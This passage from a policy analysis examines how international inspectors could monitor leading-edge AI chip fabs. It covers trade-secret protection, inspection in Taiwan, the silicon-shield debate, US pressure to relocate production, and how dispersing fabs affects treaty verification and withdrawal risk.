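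Each chip can carry a unique identifier, so inspectors can count chips exactly, whereas they have to weigh and sample nuclear material such as uranium powder. But unlike nuclear material, chips don't emit radiation, so radiation detectors at a border or factory gate can't pick them out from other electronics.

The number of visits would be manageable. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips. Weekly visits to 20 fabs would total 1,040 a year, although packaging plants, memory makers and data centres would add many more. Some private sites already have resident government inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that US regulators station two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

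Lost production could cost far more than the inspectors. Baker estimates the interruptions from checking AI chips would cost about 0.006% of world output a year, three times the figure for nuclear inspections. The estimate assumes inspectors can monitor fabs without stopping production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

A fab making 50,000 wafers a month, worth $20,000 each, would lose about $33 million for each day without production. If 20 such fabs each stopped for two days a year, the figure Baker assumes for nuclear plants, the loss would be about $1.3 billion. Keeping 30 inspectors at each of the 20 fabs, at $300,000 per inspector, would cost $180 million. Paying for more staff and instruments would therefore be worthwhile if they prevented even a short shutdown.

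### Could inspectors avoid learning trade secrets?

Chipmakers would worry most about what visitors might learn. An expert can learn something about a process from the order of the machines alone. In August 2025, according to press reports, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over stolen secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process. One of them had left TSMC for the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. Governments also worry about exposing their chipmakers to export controls. American inspectors at SMIC, for example, might find out which foreign parts the company can't do without, and Washington could then restrict exports of them.

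The usual answer is managed access, which gives inspectors only what they need to test a claim. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI inspections.

Uranium enrichment is probably the closest precedent for inspecting fabs, because gas centrifuge designs are both commercial secrets and weapons risks. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology worked out an approach with the IAEA that allows short-notice visits to the halls where the centrifuges run. Inspectors can look for suspicious changes in the pipework and take samples to check how far the plant has enriched its uranium, without studying how the centrifuges work.

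Inspectors could read the machines' serial numbers while covers hid the screens. Exposure counters could show totals without revealing recipes. Detailed production logs could stay on a computer inside the fab that the owner and the inspectors jointly controlled, and that would output only whether the numbers matched.

Yield is much harder to keep secret, because inspectors can calculate it if they know how many wafers went in and how many good dies came out. The owner could obscure it by reporting combined totals for several products, but this would also make it easier to hide missing dies. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between keeping yields secret and accounting accurately for each chip.

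Baker points out that governments have accepted similar risks before, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But those two governments were exchanging similar secrets, whereas TSMC would have far more to lose than SMIC if the two companies exchanged visits.

Fabs already let in outsiders, such as the engineers who service their machines, but a chipmaker can sue a supplier that leaks its secrets or stop buying from it. An international inspector might have legal immunity, and their home government might want the information. Hiring inspectors from countries without an advanced chip industry would reduce the risk of leaks, but few people there would know enough about a fab to notice something wrong.

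### Who would inspect in Taiwan?

Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, when the seat went to Beijing, and it can't join most treaties as a state. An agreement that left it out would not cover most of the world's leading-edge production. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to send AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. Without a special arrangement for Taiwan, TSMC's fabs there could lose their supply of new scanners.

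Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. These inspections continued after China joined the IAEA in 1984, so Beijing has tolerated international inspectors in Taiwan when their presence didn't imply that Taiwan was a state.

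The nuclear case also shows how much such an arrangement can depend on American influence. Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s despite the inspections. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, and the United States pressed Taiwan to shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent because Taiwan remains outside it and its inspection system.

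The inspectors' nationality would be the hardest question. Taiwan might accept Americans, but China would have little reason to trust them. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese officials into TSMC's fabs, for both military and commercial reasons. The most plausible compromise between the three parties to the agreement, Taiwan, China and the United States, is an international team with no American or Chinese members. China could receive data from sealed cameras and counters, and examine randomly chosen chips outside Taiwan.

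China would then have less access to TSMC's fabs than a team that included Americans would have to SMIC's. Beijing could demand the same limits on inspections in China, which would make it harder to check the Chinese fabs that outsiders know least about.

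## Does spreading fabs make conflict less likely and monitoring harder?

Many people in Taiwan and the United States believe that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it from China, an idea known as the silicon shield. *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast episode from the United States Institute of Peace, explains the reasoning: an attack would disrupt technology supply chains everywhere, so the world has a stake in peace. If that is right, building fabs in Arizona and Japan could make Taiwan less safe. Spreading fabs could also make chip production harder to monitor, because proposals to track AI chips rely on there being few fabs and suppliers.

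### Would the fabs deter an attack?

Taiwan's silicon shield could work in two ways. China might hold back because it would lose chips and trade in a war, or the United States might defend Taiwan because it needs the chips. Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, argued that TSMC can diversify only so far before it deprives Taiwan of its shield. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, says the shield substantially raises the risks of attacking Taiwan but doesn't make it invincible. But TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in a recent interview that TSMC is not a silicon shield and attributed its overseas fabs to Taiwan's shortage of electricity, according to NOWnews' *張忠謀不認為台積電是矽盾* (2026).

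The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that fabs matter little to Beijing's decision on whether to invade Taiwan, because China's leaders wanted the island long before it made chips and would want it just as much if it were a poor farming society. History partly supports this. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed, but didn't invade Taiwan itself. Something other than chips, such as the American navy, must have restrained it then. The fabs could still give Chinese leaders another reason to avoid a war they already doubt they would win.

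How much they add depends on what China would lose. Under today's export controls, a blockade would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which could make it more attractive to Beijing as a way to slow its rival. China would still lose other Taiwanese chips and much of its foreign trade, but the risk of losing Taiwan's AI chips now deters it less because of the export controls, not because of the fabs in Arizona.

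China might also attack to capture the fabs. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities to make conquest less appealing, and former national security adviser Robert O'Brien later backed destroying them. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that captured fabs would fail without American and allied machines, parts and service. Nobody knows how many months the fabs could run on existing stocks, but they would be of little long-term value to China. A threat to destroy them would therefore add little deterrence, and Chinese state media have already used talk of destroying them to portray the United States as Taiwan's enemy.

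### Would the United States fight for chips?

Poll results are mixed. In a 2025 Reagan Foundation survey, 70% of Americans supported military action if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, and 71% said Taiwan's chip production made them more likely to support a commitment to defend it (CNA, 2025). But in another 2025 survey, only 43% favoured sending troops (Kafura, Jin and colleagues, *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*). People tend to agree with a plausible reason when a pollster offers one, so the 71% figure probably overstates how much chips matter.

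Survey experiments are better evidence, because researchers change the description of a country and compare the responses. Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025) ran two for *Chips and democracy*, one during a severe global chip shortage and one after supply had stabilised. During the shortage, Americans were significantly more willing to defend a country that made advanced chips. That effect was smaller in the second experiment, while the effect of the country being a democracy was more consistent. Chipmakers again cannot get all the machines they want, so the effect of making chips may be stronger now than in a normal year. But a president deciding whether to go to war would consider much besides public opinion.

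The same study found more support for defending a country that builds advanced chip plants in the United States. TSMC's Arizona fabs may therefore win Taiwan some goodwill, though they also reduce American dependence on it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* similarly argues that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could reinforce the shield.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's investment could give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help drag it into a war with a nuclear power. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) also argues against intervention. Both are about what Washington should do, but Goldstein's warning also assumes that chips could influence its decision. Templeman and Mastro, in *Deepening US-Taiwan Cooperation through Semiconductors*,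 argue that American interests in Taiwan are older than its chip companies and will outlast any particular supply chain. If they are right, moving some fabs would have little effect on Washington's decision.

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Washington doesn't want a lack of chips for its weapons to leave it unable to fight a war over Taiwan. Fabs in Arizona could therefore give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan but make it better able to do so.

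The United States' reason for defending Taiwan won't disappear soon. In the central projection given earlier, Taiwan still has 64% of the world's capacity at 2 nm and beyond in 2030, and 58% in 2035. Its share falls to 30% by 2035 only in the high case. The fear that fabs in Arizona will make Taiwan expendable therefore applies to the mid-2030s at the earliest.

Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) draws a warning for Taiwan from the American Civil War. The southern states had supplied more than three-quarters of Britain's cotton and expected Britain to intervene on their side. Britain used its stockpiles, bought more from India and Egypt, and stayed out despite mass unemployment in its mill towns. Taiwan's position is stronger because a fab takes far longer to replace than a cotton field. But buyers who fear losing a supplier look for another, and the more Taiwan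 stresses that the world can't do without it, the more reason other governments have to pay for substitutes.

Taiwanese opinion is divided. In a 2023 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, 44.6% accepted the idea of the shield and 47.9% did not, according to the Taipei Times. In a February 2025 poll, 62.5% agreed that the chip industry would prompt Western military intervention and 30.8% disagreed (Taipei Times, 2025). The questions differed, so the higher figure may not reflect a real rise in support for the idea. Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* reports a sharp split over whether TSMC's investment in the United States strengthens or weakens Taiwan's security.

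These polls measure how much people believe in the shield, and that belief could be harmful if voters treat chips as a substitute for weapons. Support for higher defence spending drops sharply when a question mentions higher taxes, according to Stanford APARC. In *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026), former White House official David Feith called underinvestment in defence a concern even though Taiwan's role in AI is irreplaceable for now. He said military deterrence has to protect the chip industry.

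### The American aim of moving 40%

In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Taiwan could move half its chip supply chain to the United States in return for "some kind of security guarantee". Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun refused, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). After the January 2026 trade deal, Lutnick said the aim was 40% and threatened 100% tariffs on Taiwanese chip companies that don't build in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. The Stimson Center says officials want the move by 2028.

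Cheng told the American negotiators that moving 40% of Taiwan's chip production to the United States was "impossible", according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026). Taiwan's official position is that its companies may add capacity abroad only after they have built fabs in Taiwan and confirmed they can mass-produce there. Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026) reports that Cheng called the January deal an "extension and expansion" of the industry rather than a relocation.

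Other Taiwanese leaders emphasise different benefits. President Lai Ching-te says the industry's overseas links strengthen Taiwan's international ties and make supply more resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026). Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung calls Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in America's AI ambitions, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). These messages conflict a little, because each fab abroad makes Taiwan less indispensable. The government reconciles them by keeping the newest process at home.

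Critics in Taiwan doubt that this will be enough. China News Service's *台积电拟扩大在美投资 舆论忧先进制程加速外移* (2026) relays a commentary from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News complaining that Taiwan bears both the geopolitical risk and the loss of capacity. China News Service is a Chinese state agency and has an interest in spreading distrust of Washington, but the worry is common in Taiwan. In the February 2025 poll, 84.8% opposed letting TSMC take its 2 nm process to the United States. China News Service also reports that TSMC has since applied for tax breaks for a $21.7 billion site in Texas that would run 2 nm and newer processes.

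Neither government has published a way to measure the 40%, but the tariff quota in the January deal may explain the number. Let s be the share of TSMC's capacity in the United States. Once its American fabs are complete, TSMC may import 1.5 times their capacity duty-free, and its remaining capacity is 1 − s. The quota covers all of that capacity when

1.5s = 1 − s

which gives s = 40%. The Decoder reports the same threshold from Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein. TSMC would need a smaller share in practice, because it also sells Taiwanese chips to other countries. While its fabs are under construction and the multiple is 2.5, planned American capacity of about 29% of the total would be enough.

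TSMC is far from having 40% of its capacity for its newest processes in Arizona. In the central projection, Arizona has 19% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond in 2035, or 120,000 wafers a month. It would need about 337,000 to reach 40% if capacity in Taiwan grew as projected. TSMC can't meet the goal by 2028 because Phoenix isn't expected to make N2 chips until 2029. The 40% figure is more useful to Washington for bargaining than for planning production.

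### How dispersal complicates monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten's case for tracking every new AI chip depends on production being concentrated in a few places. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

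Extra sites alone are a small problem. At the earlier estimate of 30 inspectors per fab, ten more fabs would cost about $90 million a year to inspect, very little beside the cost of building them. Extra host countries matter more, because each has its own laws, secrets and disputes, and each can refuse entry. If k hosts each have a probability q of refusing inspection, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is

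1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5%, the chance is 14% for three hosts and 40% for ten. Real decisions would not be independent. Allies might stay together under American pressure, or one refusal might encourage others.

If capacity were spread evenly, each country that refused monitoring would account for a smaller share of production, but even a small share could be dangerous. A tenth of the capacity projected for 2030 is about 50,000 wafers a month, enough for roughly 700,000 two-die accelerators if memory and packaging were available. Leaving that much unmonitored would seriously weaken a treaty, even though a buyer could cope with losing the same share of the world's supply.

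Spreading fabs has so far added few new host countries. Most of the planned capacity outside Taiwan is in the United States, which would have to join any serious agreement anyway. Moving production from Tainan to Phoenix adds a site but no new host, and it puts more of the capacity in a country that can sign treaties as a state. A first leading-edge fab in a Gulf state would complicate monitoring more than another five in Arizona, because it would add a new host.

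Inspectors would also keep some advantages of concentration. ASML would still supply every EUV scanner outside China, so its delivery and service records would cover new and old fabs. TSMC would run many of those fabs with shared recipes and software, so auditors could compare records across sites.

New fabs may be easier to inspect than old ones. Builders can install cameras, exposure counters and secure computers before production begins, while adding them later might mean stopping machines. Governments could require this equipment as a condition of a subsidy. They would have to act soon, because several fabs due by 2030 are already under construction. Rival governments would also need to agree on the equipment before it was installed.

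A government with its own secure supply of chips might also accept inspection more readily, because it would worry less that rivals could use an agreement to cut it off. No one has tested this, and a secure supply could instead make a government less willing to accept inspection. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they regulate AI to an agreed standard. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside its proposed agreement, and offer members supervised computing power. A country that makes enough chips for itself has less to gain from either offer. Secure supply would probably make inspection more acceptable to a government that mainly fears a cutoff, and less acceptable to one that wants to build AI without supervision.

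### Could a country join, build fabs and leave?

This risk is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts exports of chipmaking machines more than exports of chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips for monitored use, with approval presumed, but sales of machines would carry no such presumption. According to the draft's notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can supply new ones for many years.

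Suppose two countries leave the agreement, one with a million imported accelerators and the other with a fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month. The first has a fixed stock that ages and breaks down. The second could make 145,000 accelerators a month, at 29 working dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, and overtake the first in about seven months. By the earlier estimate, its fab would need only three EUV scanners, though the country would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

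Countries can abandon arms control agreements. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. MIRI's agreement would give other members more warning, because a departing country would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could support superintelligence. If it later moved towards building superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, cyber operations or, in extreme cases, physical attacks on its hardware. But a government determined to leave might ignore the 12-month duty, and one with nuclear weapons could probably deter an attack.

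The need for outside supplies is a stronger safeguard, because if the host withdrew, its former partners could slow the fab by withholding engineers, photoresist and spare parts. Limiting the stocks a host may keep would make this more effective. But large stocks, local engineers and local suppliers would also keep a fab running during a blockade of Taiwan. Because the same preparations would help a host withstand a cutoff imposed as punishment, making a fab more resilient weakens the protection against withdrawal. Which matters more depends on the host.

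### Three ways to arrange production

The table compares keeping most leading-edge production in Taiwan, spreading it among American allies, and spreading it to rivals or neutral states that accept inspection. The ratings are judgements.

| Test | Mostly in Taiwan | Among allies | Including rivals or neutral states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low: one blockade could stop most output | Higher, if packaging and memory spread too | Potentially highest, but a rival could withhold its share |
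| Ease of checking | Few sites, but Taiwan's legal status gets in the way | More sites, mostly in countries likely to join | Most hosts, with the least trust between them |
| Risk of withdrawal | Low, because few other countries gain fabs | Low to moderate | High |
| Fairness to countries without fabs | Low: they depend on Taiwan and its partners | Low: allies control supply | Slightly better, though few countries can afford a fab |

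Chinese fabs exist under all three arrangements, so an agreement that didn't inspect them would be incomplete even if every other advanced fab were in Taiwan. Including rivals in the third arrangement would mean helping China build better fabs, for example by selling it EUV scanners in return for inspections. This offer could persuade Beijing to open SMIC's existing fabs to inspectors. But if China withdrew from the agreement after the scanners were running, other countries could not easily take them back. Selling inspected chips would be a safer first step, because the sellers could stop at any time and the chips already sold would become outdated.

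A fab in a neutral state poses a smaller military risk, but a company would have to take scarce scanners and engineers from other projects to build it. The fab might supply countries that both the United States and China were trying to pressure. It would also add a host country whose loyalties could change during the fab's lifetime.

Spreading fabs among allies is the best of the three for the next decade. It reduces the damage a blockade could do, and the likely hosts would probably join any workable agreement. The United States has started to organise such a group through Pax Silica, an initiative on secure chip supply chains whose declaration has 25 signatories. They include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Voice of America. Taiwan, the main producer, takes part but isn't a signatory, so it lacks equal formal status even in this friendly group.

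This arrangement does little for countries without fabs. They would have to accept rules written by chip producers, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the costs of monitoring to burden small economies most. The team suggests that richer members pay more of those costs and share supervised computing power. Guaranteed access to chips would help most of these countries sooner than a fab of their own, and cost far less. But producers would have to honor the guarantee in a shortage, when they would most want to keep the chips for themselves.
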